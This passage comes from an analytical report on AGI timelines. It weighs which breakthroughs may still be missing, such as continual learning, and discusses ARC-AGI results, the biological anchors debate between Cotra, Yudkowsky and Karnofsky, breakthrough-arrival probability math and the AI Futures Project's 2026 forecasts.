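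These experiments make it more plausible that the problem needs no paradigm shift, as Khoja and Hiscott expected. They don't show that a leading model can learn on the job for months without forgetting or picking up errors. They also show how hard it is to count breakthroughs. Google's method grew out of about two years of related designs by the same group, so if it works at full scale, one observer could call it the missing breakthrough and another routine progress. The only remedy is to say beforehand what would count as a solution, such as a model that works at a company for six months and does the job better at the end than a fresh copy with access to the same files.

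### How older lists turned out

In 2019, Gleave named four serious roadblocks: memory, transferring skills from one task to another, moving robots from simulation to the real world, and the huge number of examples that networks need. He couldn't see one simple trick that would solve them all, but he found it "somewhat plausible" that existing algorithms would do much better with 10,000 times the computing power.

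That experiment has more or less taken place. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2, released in 2019, and both models learn mainly by predicting text. The extra power greatly improved transfer, since a single model could now write code, summarise a contract and pass a law exam. It did nothing for long-term memory storage, where GPT-4 scored zero, and it didn't make learning much more efficient. In August 2025, Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* was still asking how teenagers learn to drive 10,000 times faster than Waymo's self-driving cars.

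Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, also listed conceptual breakthroughs that he thought were still to come, in *Human Compatible* (2019). Here is how his list looks now:

- Language and common sense. GPT-4 already got full marks for common sense from Hendrycks and colleagues, and GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing. Most of the improvement came from larger models and more data, using a network design that existed before the book.
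- Cumulative learning of concepts and theories. A model can build on what it reads within one conversation, but it usually can't carry the result into the next one. This is still close to the gap that Khoja and Hiscott identified.
- Discovering high-level actions, so that a system can plan "go to the airport" without planning every muscle movement. AI agents now carry out long computer tasks. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, succeeded at 72.6 percent of the tasks in one test and took about 40 minutes over each. Whether it has discovered new kinds of action or learned them from human examples is harder to say.
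- Managing mental activity, which means choosing what is worth thinking about. Reasoning models do some of this, but Second Thoughts noted reports that GPT-5 often misjudged which questions needed careful thought.

Both men identified real gaps but were less good at predicting what would close them. Russell expected progress to come from a new idea, but it came mostly from scale. Scale may not supply the abilities still on the lists, since it has failed to do so thus far. Gleave described memory as a problem in 2019, and GPT-5 scored zero only on memory, so memory is a better candidate for needing a real breakthrough than common sense was.

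Lists can also fail when a machine gains the listed ability but still isn't generally intelligent. Many people regarded the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, as a strong indicator of AGI. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that in 2025 people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. But leading models of the time still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

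### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to resist memorisation. Each one shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule is applied, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When he and Mike Knoop launched a prize for solving them in June 2024, they said progress towards AGI had stalled and new ideas were needed.

Six months later OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved most of the original puzzles, and Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. He could reasonably say that he had been right and that the new idea had arrived. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. That May, o3 scored 3.0 percent on it, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Reasoning models already existed when that rise began, and no company has announced another idea of comparable size since. But companies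 keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from new ideas and how much from more training.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places a system in a small game without instructions and leaves it to discover the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a lowest common denominator of what real tasks demand. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent under the standard test and 99.9 percent when the surrounding software let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Ordinary engineering therefore supplied a limited form of memory that raised the score by 37 points.

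This shows that a low score may reflect the test's restrictions as well as a missing idea. It doesn't show that software can replace continual learning, because the game is much shorter than a job. A high score doesn't prove that nothing is missing. The organisers told Live Science (*OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*) that a perfect result would not prove AGI, since closed puzzles with fixed rules don't capture the complexity of the real world.

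### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

Khoja and Hiscott use the first reasoning models as their example of a standard breakthrough. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers train it to write steps that lead to correct results.

There is a good argument that reasoning models only extended existing methods. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models do better when they write out their steps, and reinforcement learning is decades older. The underlying network was still a language model. A researcher in 2019 could have understood the method in an afternoon, so it would hardly count as a breakthrough by Gleave's looser definition.

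The opposing argument is that larger models trained in the old way didn't gain the same ability. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025 without training it to reason in this way. By OpenAI's own figures, it solved 36.7 percent of problems from a mathematics competition, while the reasoning model o3-mini, which was much cheaper to run, solved 87.3 percent. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a similar pattern. The best score without reasoning rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, while reasoning models raised the record by more than 9 points between November 2025 and June 2026. Companies also spent far more on computing power by then, so the index alone can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of more computing power.

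I would call reasoning models a breakthrough in what AI could do but a modest one in ideas, since they combined methods researchers already had. It is acceptable to count them as a breakthrough or not, as long as the speaker applies the same standard to later advances. If someone says AGI needs three more breakthroughs but then calls every advance of this size mere engineering, their count will still be three when AGI arrives.

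### What researchers say is missing now

The usual evidence that experts expect more breakthroughs is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its March 2025 report on the future of AI research found that 76 percent of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were from universities.

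The result fits Field's finding that only 27 percent of his respondents thought existing machine-learning paradigms could produce AGI. But we can't infer from the result how many breakthroughs are missing or how large they are. One respondent might count reinforcement learning on language models as a current approach and another as a new one, as with Gleave's two definitions. People who volunteer for a society's survey may also differ from the researchers who build the largest models. And if 76 percent of people think something is unlikely, that doesn't mean there is a 76 percent chance it won't happen.

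Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that he suspected one or two more big breakthroughs would be needed besides scaling. In April 2026 he named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By October he expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", described in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. The test is clear, but nearly every capable human would fail it, so it sets a much higher bar than this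 report's definition of AGI.

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that AGI was about a decade away, and he too named continual learning as one of the missing pieces. A month later Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, said that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, and that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He didn't claim to know how many ideas it would take to fix this. LeCun wants a new architecture. According to Sequoia Capital's summary, Sutton says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, but that fraction doesn't establish how many ideas the rest would need.

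At the other extreme, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people may look back on it as the model that marked the creation of AGI. That would mean no breakthroughs remain. OpenAI had a product to promote, but the others have interests too. LeCun and Sutton, for example, run companies trying to supply what they say is missing.

The overlap between the lists is more informative than the totals. Hassabis, Karpathy, Khoja and Hiscott all name continual learning, and Sutton's company is built around it. The four read the same papers and use the same products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. Still, it is better evidence that continual learning is missing than that it is the only thing missing.

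### Counting ideas that nobody has had

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to distrust every count of remaining breakthroughs. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge and "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". To predict the content of a discovery in full, you would have to state it, and then you would already have made it.

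The physicist David Deutsch developed this idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he uses "prophecy" for claims to know things that depend on knowledge nobody has yet created. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he applied his philosophy of knowledge to AI. He argued that AGI requires an explanation of how minds create new knowledge, and that more computing power won't produce one. Yet he also thought it plausible that only a single idea was missing.

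Popper's argument shows that we can't know the content of a missing idea, but it doesn't rule out estimating the chance that someone will have it. A crossword solver who finishes nine puzzles out of ten can estimate her chance of finishing tomorrow's without knowing any of the answers. We can also describe what an idea must achieve before anyone has it, as doctors do when they say what a vaccine should prevent. A list of missing abilities is a description of this kind. Estimating the chance of a breakthrough is difficult for AGI because nobody has a comparable record of past successes and failures.

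The argument is a stronger objection to an exact count. To say that one breakthrough remains, someone would have to know that solving it won't expose another gap. Second Thoughts compares this to the film shows at a computer graphics conference in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year's films looked astonishingly real until the next year's showed what they had lacked, such as shadows or hair that moved properly. Similarly, an AI that could learn for months might turn out to have poor judgment about what to learn, and nobody can test for that while the AI forgets everything overnight. A count of known gaps should be treated as a minimum, unless one idea closes several of them or workarounds make some unimportant.

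Henning goes further in *Continual Learning* and argues that the absence of continual learning makes AGI's arrival impossible to predict. He is right if he means that nobody can name the year. But then someone who uses Popper to dismiss a forecast of AGI by 2030 can't also assure us that it won't come before 2060. The argument also applies only if AGI needs an unknown idea.

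## Turn missing breakthroughs into a date

A count of missing breakthroughs gives no date until someone adds how fast breakthroughs arrive. As an illustration, suppose they arrive at random, one every five years on average, and AGI follows as soon as the last missing one does. If *k* breakthroughs are missing, the chance of AGI within a given period is

P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!),

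where *m* is the average number of breakthroughs in that period. Over ten years *m* is 2, so the chance is 1 − e⁻², or 86 percent, if one breakthrough is missing, and 1 − 5e⁻², or 32 percent, if three are.

| Missing breakthroughs | AGI within 10 years | Within 10 years, research twice as fast | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 98% | over 99% |
| Three | 32% | 76% | 94% |
| Even odds on one or three | 59% | 87% | 97% |

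Both the number of missing breakthroughs and their arrival rate depend on the assumed model of AGI, because only breakthroughs that AGI needs should count. If half of the breakthroughs used to estimate the rate turn out to be irrelevant, useful ones arrive every ten years, and the chance that three arrive within a decade falls from 32 to 8 percent. Someone who thinks nothing is missing can't use the formula and has to forecast computing power and engineering instead.

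*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025, takes a similar approach. It defines AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95 percent of economic activity. In its slow scenario, AGI needs several more advances as large as reasoning models, one arrives every few years, and AI only doubles the speed of the researchers looking for them, so the world is still recognisable in 2035. AGI within three or four years would require at least one such advance a year. The two scenarios differ mainly in how often these advances arrive. The essay estimates that rate from a single case, the one major breakthrough in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3.

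### Counting past insights and past failures

Researchers at the Median Group built a model that assumes AI progress comes from insights, meaning advances in understanding that let a machine do more with the same resources. According to Epoch AI's review of timeline models, they listed past discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, an influential neural-network design, and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. Users of the model then supply a probability distribution for the share of the necessary insights that people already have.

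The forecast depends almost entirely on that share. If 75 years of work had produced 90 percent of the insights by 2020, finding the rest at the same rate would take about 8 more years. If it had produced half of them, the rest would take 75 years, and if it had produced a tenth, 675 years. Nobody knows the share, so the model's forecast spans many centuries, with an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and a median date after the year 3000.

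The straight line is also doubtful, because researchers may have made the easy discoveries first, or a growing field may make discoveries faster. A bigger problem is that much of the progress since 2019 came from computing power, which the model deliberately leaves out. The fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet isn't evidence for the model, because nearly every other forecast allowed for that too. The model is most useful to people already convinced that AGI needs many new ideas.

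The 20 percent estimate that Karnofsky cited for AGI by 2100 came from Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors (2021), which use only the length and scale of past efforts and the fact that none has succeeded. They start from Laplace's rule of succession, under which the next attempt after *n* failures and no successes has a 1/(*n* + 2) probability of succeeding. If each year since 1956 is one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020, and the rule gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

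But Laplace's rule also implies that AI's founders had an even chance of success in their first year. Davidson replaced it with a family of rules in which the forecaster chooses that first chance, *p*. In the simplest version the next attempt succeeds with probability

1/(*n* + 1/*p*).

Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the probability of AGI by 2036 drops to about 9 percent. The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years gives more weight to recent times, when far more people have worked on AI.

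This method uses no model of AGI, so it can't rest on an incorrect one. But it also leaves out everything AI systems can do, and would give the same answer today if the best program still struggled with draughts. It therefore works better as a starting point, to revise in light of other evidence, than as a forecast.

Epoch AI's staff also weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be essentially right. Some of the percentages are interpolated, and the models do not all forecast exactly the same event.

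| Model | What it extrapolates | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computing power for training | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Past effort without success | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Past jumps to faster economic growth | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 |
| Insight model | Past discoveries | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 |
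| Whole brain emulation | Technology for copying a brain in software | 1% | 25% | 88% | 0.03 |

Epoch AI suggests that the late dates mostly represent futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs, while the early ones extend understood trends. The weights people give the forecasts therefore partly reflect whether they think AGI needs such breakthroughs. One member of Epoch's staff gave biological anchors ten times the weight of semi-informative priors, while another gave the priors slightly more weight than the anchors.

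### How biological anchors work

The model with the most weight came from Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she wrote a 169-page report on the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her calculation starts from the case in which no breakthrough is missing and asks when someone could afford to build such a system by brute force. It has four steps:

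1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how much computation the largest project could buy each year, given falling prices and rising budgets.
4. Find the year in which the project can afford what the training requires.

The anchors belong to the first step. Nobody knows how much computation a transformative system needs, so Cotra took several guesses from biology. One is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another is all the computation animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. The rest assume a neural network about as large as the brain or the genome, and differ in how long the system must work on a task before it learns whether it did well. The estimates ran from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations, while training GPT-3,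 the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³. Cotra weighted the estimates and combined them. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute, gives her forecast as a 10 percent chance of a transformative system by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky attacked the report's model of AGI in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, close to his date, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

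Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Moravec had a graph of available computing power but almost no information about the other two. Cotra replaced his figure for the computing power needed to run a brain with figures for training one, but in Yudkowsky's view she still didn't know the quantity that mattered.

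He compares this to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. They also use computation differently. He argues that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how brains compute than about how they consume energy.

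Cotra's report did allow for better algorithms, which she expected to halve the necessary computation every two to three years. When Yudkowsky applied that rate to the past, it seemed to imply that programmers with the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, which came a decade later, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. But in 2006 researchers could barely train a network more than a few layers deep, and adding computing power to one that didn't work would have achieved little. Some new ideas make a task possible for the first time, and a steady reduction in the computation needed cannot represent them.

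So far this argument resembles the critics' complaint about alignment concerns, since both object to assuming that AGI will be a larger version of current systems. But Yudkowsky concluded that AGI would probably come sooner than the report said. He expected that researchers would probably find more efficient methods within thirty years, so he thought the resources needed for the brute-force route were little guide to when AGI would arrive. Critics who show that a forecast uses the wrong model haven't yet shown whether its date is too early or too late.

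He also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that any forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was about thirty years away.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered that the report estimated when one expensive route to AGI would become affordable, and didn't assume that AGI would come from the methods of 2020. By then somebody would plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on when AGI will arrive.

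Cotra had discussed other routes herself. She expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, when data or testing might hold developers back even if they could afford the computation. She expected it to understate the chance for dates as late as 2075, since people would probably have found a different route by then. Because these errors are in opposite directions, she treated the median as a rough central estimate.

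Karnofsky thought Platt's law was weak evidence. His own median estimate was forty years away, and some readers of the report estimated fifteen or less. He also defended Moravec, arguing that if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, then Moravec's 1988 prediction of "about 2010" was better than those of nearly all his contemporaries, who weren't expecting AGI at all.

This reply answers the complaint that the report ignored other designs, but the upper limit holds only if the brute-force route works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky agreed that the exact design of GPT-3 would probably not be enough, but he thought something fairly close to it might be, given enough computing power and decades of further work. They disagreed about how much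 is missing, and the anchors cannot resolve that disagreement.

### What the forecast got wrong

Alexander returned to the dispute in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which argues that Cotra was right to expect computing power to drive progress, and roughly right about budgets and chip prices. The date she forecast now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because of one number.

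That number is the speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied chiefly on a 2020 paper that measured how much less computation newer programs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 they needed about 44 times less, so the computation required had halved roughly every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because nobody could measure it and optimise for it directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2019 AlexNet's task was easy. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

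Her assumptions implied that effective computing power, which combines more computation with better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold. If the gap to AGI is *G* factors of ten and effective computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, closing the gap takes

G / log₁₀ *g* years.

Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 22 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it is 10.7-fold. An anchor that was too high by a factor of ten would move the date by less than two years at the slower rate. An error in the growth rate therefore mattered far more than an error in the anchors, though critics had spent much of their effort on how strange the anchors were.

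In 2023, Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put measured growth rates into that version and got 2030.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical, arguing that averaging several estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the method that produced them has no connection to reality. More than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, which should have made people suspicious of the other anchors too. Alexander replies in effect that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the most sensible one alone gives nearly the same date. This supports the median but not the width of the forecast, which gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now expect.

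The two essays also disagree about whether reasoning models were the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. Alexander thinks the change was too small. *Contra Alexander* says it was large enough, because GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with probably less than ten times the training computation, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter replied that reasoning models gained about two years and cannot go much further, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't specify how large an idea he had in mind, though he did say that even a modest improvement within deep learning could make Cotra's numbers wrong.

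Both retrospectives compare the 2020 forecast with newer forecasts because there is no agreed arrival date to check it against. If progress stalls for twenty years, Cotra's median will look accurate again. But the growth rates have been measured, and she was wrong about them.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecast on a trend in what AI can do instead of on the brain. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The group extends this trend to a level that would let AI replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, a milestone it calls an Automated Coder. Its later milestone, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is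 stricter than this report's definition of AGI.

The model treats past breakthroughs, such as reasoning models, as part of the trend and doesn't list the ones still missing. Extending the trend therefore assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving as needed or that none will be needed. The forecasters adjust the results by hand to allow for the chance that this assumption is wrong. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. He also put a 10 percent chance on dates after 2085.

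Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said the limits most likely to be real were in continual learning and learning from few examples. He considered treating new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend changes slope, which would bring the arrival-rate example into the model. But he wasn't sure that automating AI research requires either ability, because companies might make up for slow learning by pooling the experience of every copy of a system, and for fixed weights by updating them often. He still put the chance of no AGI by 2050 at 6 percent.

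The dates have moved a good deal. The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model, mostly because the group had improved how it modelled AI research, not because of new evidence. By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because measured progress was faster and partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

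In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the date, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar answers, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. This agreement deserves only modest weight, because all three extend recent trends in the same language models, and the same few people chose the uncertain numbers in each. If language models lack something that more training can't supply, all three dates will be too early. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent, partly to account for unknown factors. The group now forecasts on the assumption that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a pause by governments or companies would make the dates later without proving the model wrong.

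Recent evidence favours the people who expected trends to continue. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 many people in the industry thought agents would need continual learning or another major advance before they could do significant jobs. Two months later programmers were handing whole projects to agents, and as far as he could tell there had been no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. Cotra, who now works at METR, reported in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

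These obstacles may still matter for AGI, since AI companies can train most easily for well-specified programming. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR that when a model averages a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, it always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. An employer could not replace its staff with a system like that.

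Surveys give later dates, but the answers depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines to outperform people at every task, and 2116 for every occupation to be fully automated. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference must come from how respondents understood the questions.

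### When AI speeds up the search

Doubling the speed of research raised the three-breakthrough case from 32 to 76 percent, so a forecast depends heavily on how much AI will speed up research. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming now vary widely. Anthropic's employees put the speedup at about 1.25 times in late 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected the most from AI were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was 2 times.

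He expects the gain (the speedup minus 1) to double every five months, and he treats a 20-fold speedup as the sign of an Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. An Automated Coder would then arrive in the spring of 2028.

A 20-fold speedup in programming would not make breakthroughs arrive 20 times as fast. If programming is a fraction *f* of the work and AI speeds it up by a factor *s*, all of the work speeds up by

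1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If programming is half of the work of research, making programming 20 times as fast makes research only 1.9 times as fast, about the same as in the slow scenario from early 2025. If programming is nine tenths of the work, research becomes 6.9 times as fast. The rest of the work includes choosing which experiments to run and waiting for them to finish. If the missing ideas depend mostly on good judgement about what to try, faster programming will help less.

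New ideas may also become harder to find. The AI Futures Project's earlier model did not account for this, so a permanent doubling of research effort permanently doubled the rate of progress. The project corrected that in December and modelled what happens once AI does all the research and improves only in its judgement about experiments. In the median case, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before, whereas under the earlier assumptions it would have taken about 30 percent less time than the one before.

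If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 26 years in the first case and a little over 3 years in the second. Adding computing power would shorten both. The group gives a 38 percent chance that successive doublings get faster, so its model allows for either outcome. The disagreement is about research in which AI does all the work, which nobody has yet observed.

A forecaster who says that three breakthroughs are missing should also say whether they expect humans or AI to find them. An estimate of "decades away" might be reasonable at the pace of human researchers but too long if AI can do most of the research before it becomes AGI. It is also a mistake to assume that AI will find whatever is missing because it is good at programming.

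### What a late date says about the danger

If three breakthroughs are missing and AGI would carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the illustration puts the overall risk at about 3 percent within ten years. Within thirty years the risk is more than 9 percent, because AGI will very probably have arrived by then. The delay hardly changes the thirty-year risk, and it doesn't change the 10 percent chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

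The extra years can lower that 10 percent only if people use them. Researchers could find better alignment methods, and governments could learn how to enforce rules. In the slow scenario of *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, people in 2035 still have the opportunity to make sure AI turns out well. They will have wasted it if they spent the decade assuming that a distant problem needed no work.

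The reason for the delay also matters. If AGI is late because governments slow down the companies building it, safety researchers can keep studying systems much like the eventual one. But if it is late because it needs a new idea, they may have to discard some of that work, as they would for LeCun's agent. Kokotajlo has also suggested, without claiming to be sure, that a late AGI might improve itself extremely fast, because the world would have built far more computing power by the time someone found the missing idea. The people who expect AGI latest therefore can't assume they will have the most warning.

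People can also know that a danger is growing without knowing when it will arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If that were true, nobody could calculate the date of the disaster, because nobody knows the current minimum, but people would still have good reason to start working on the problem.
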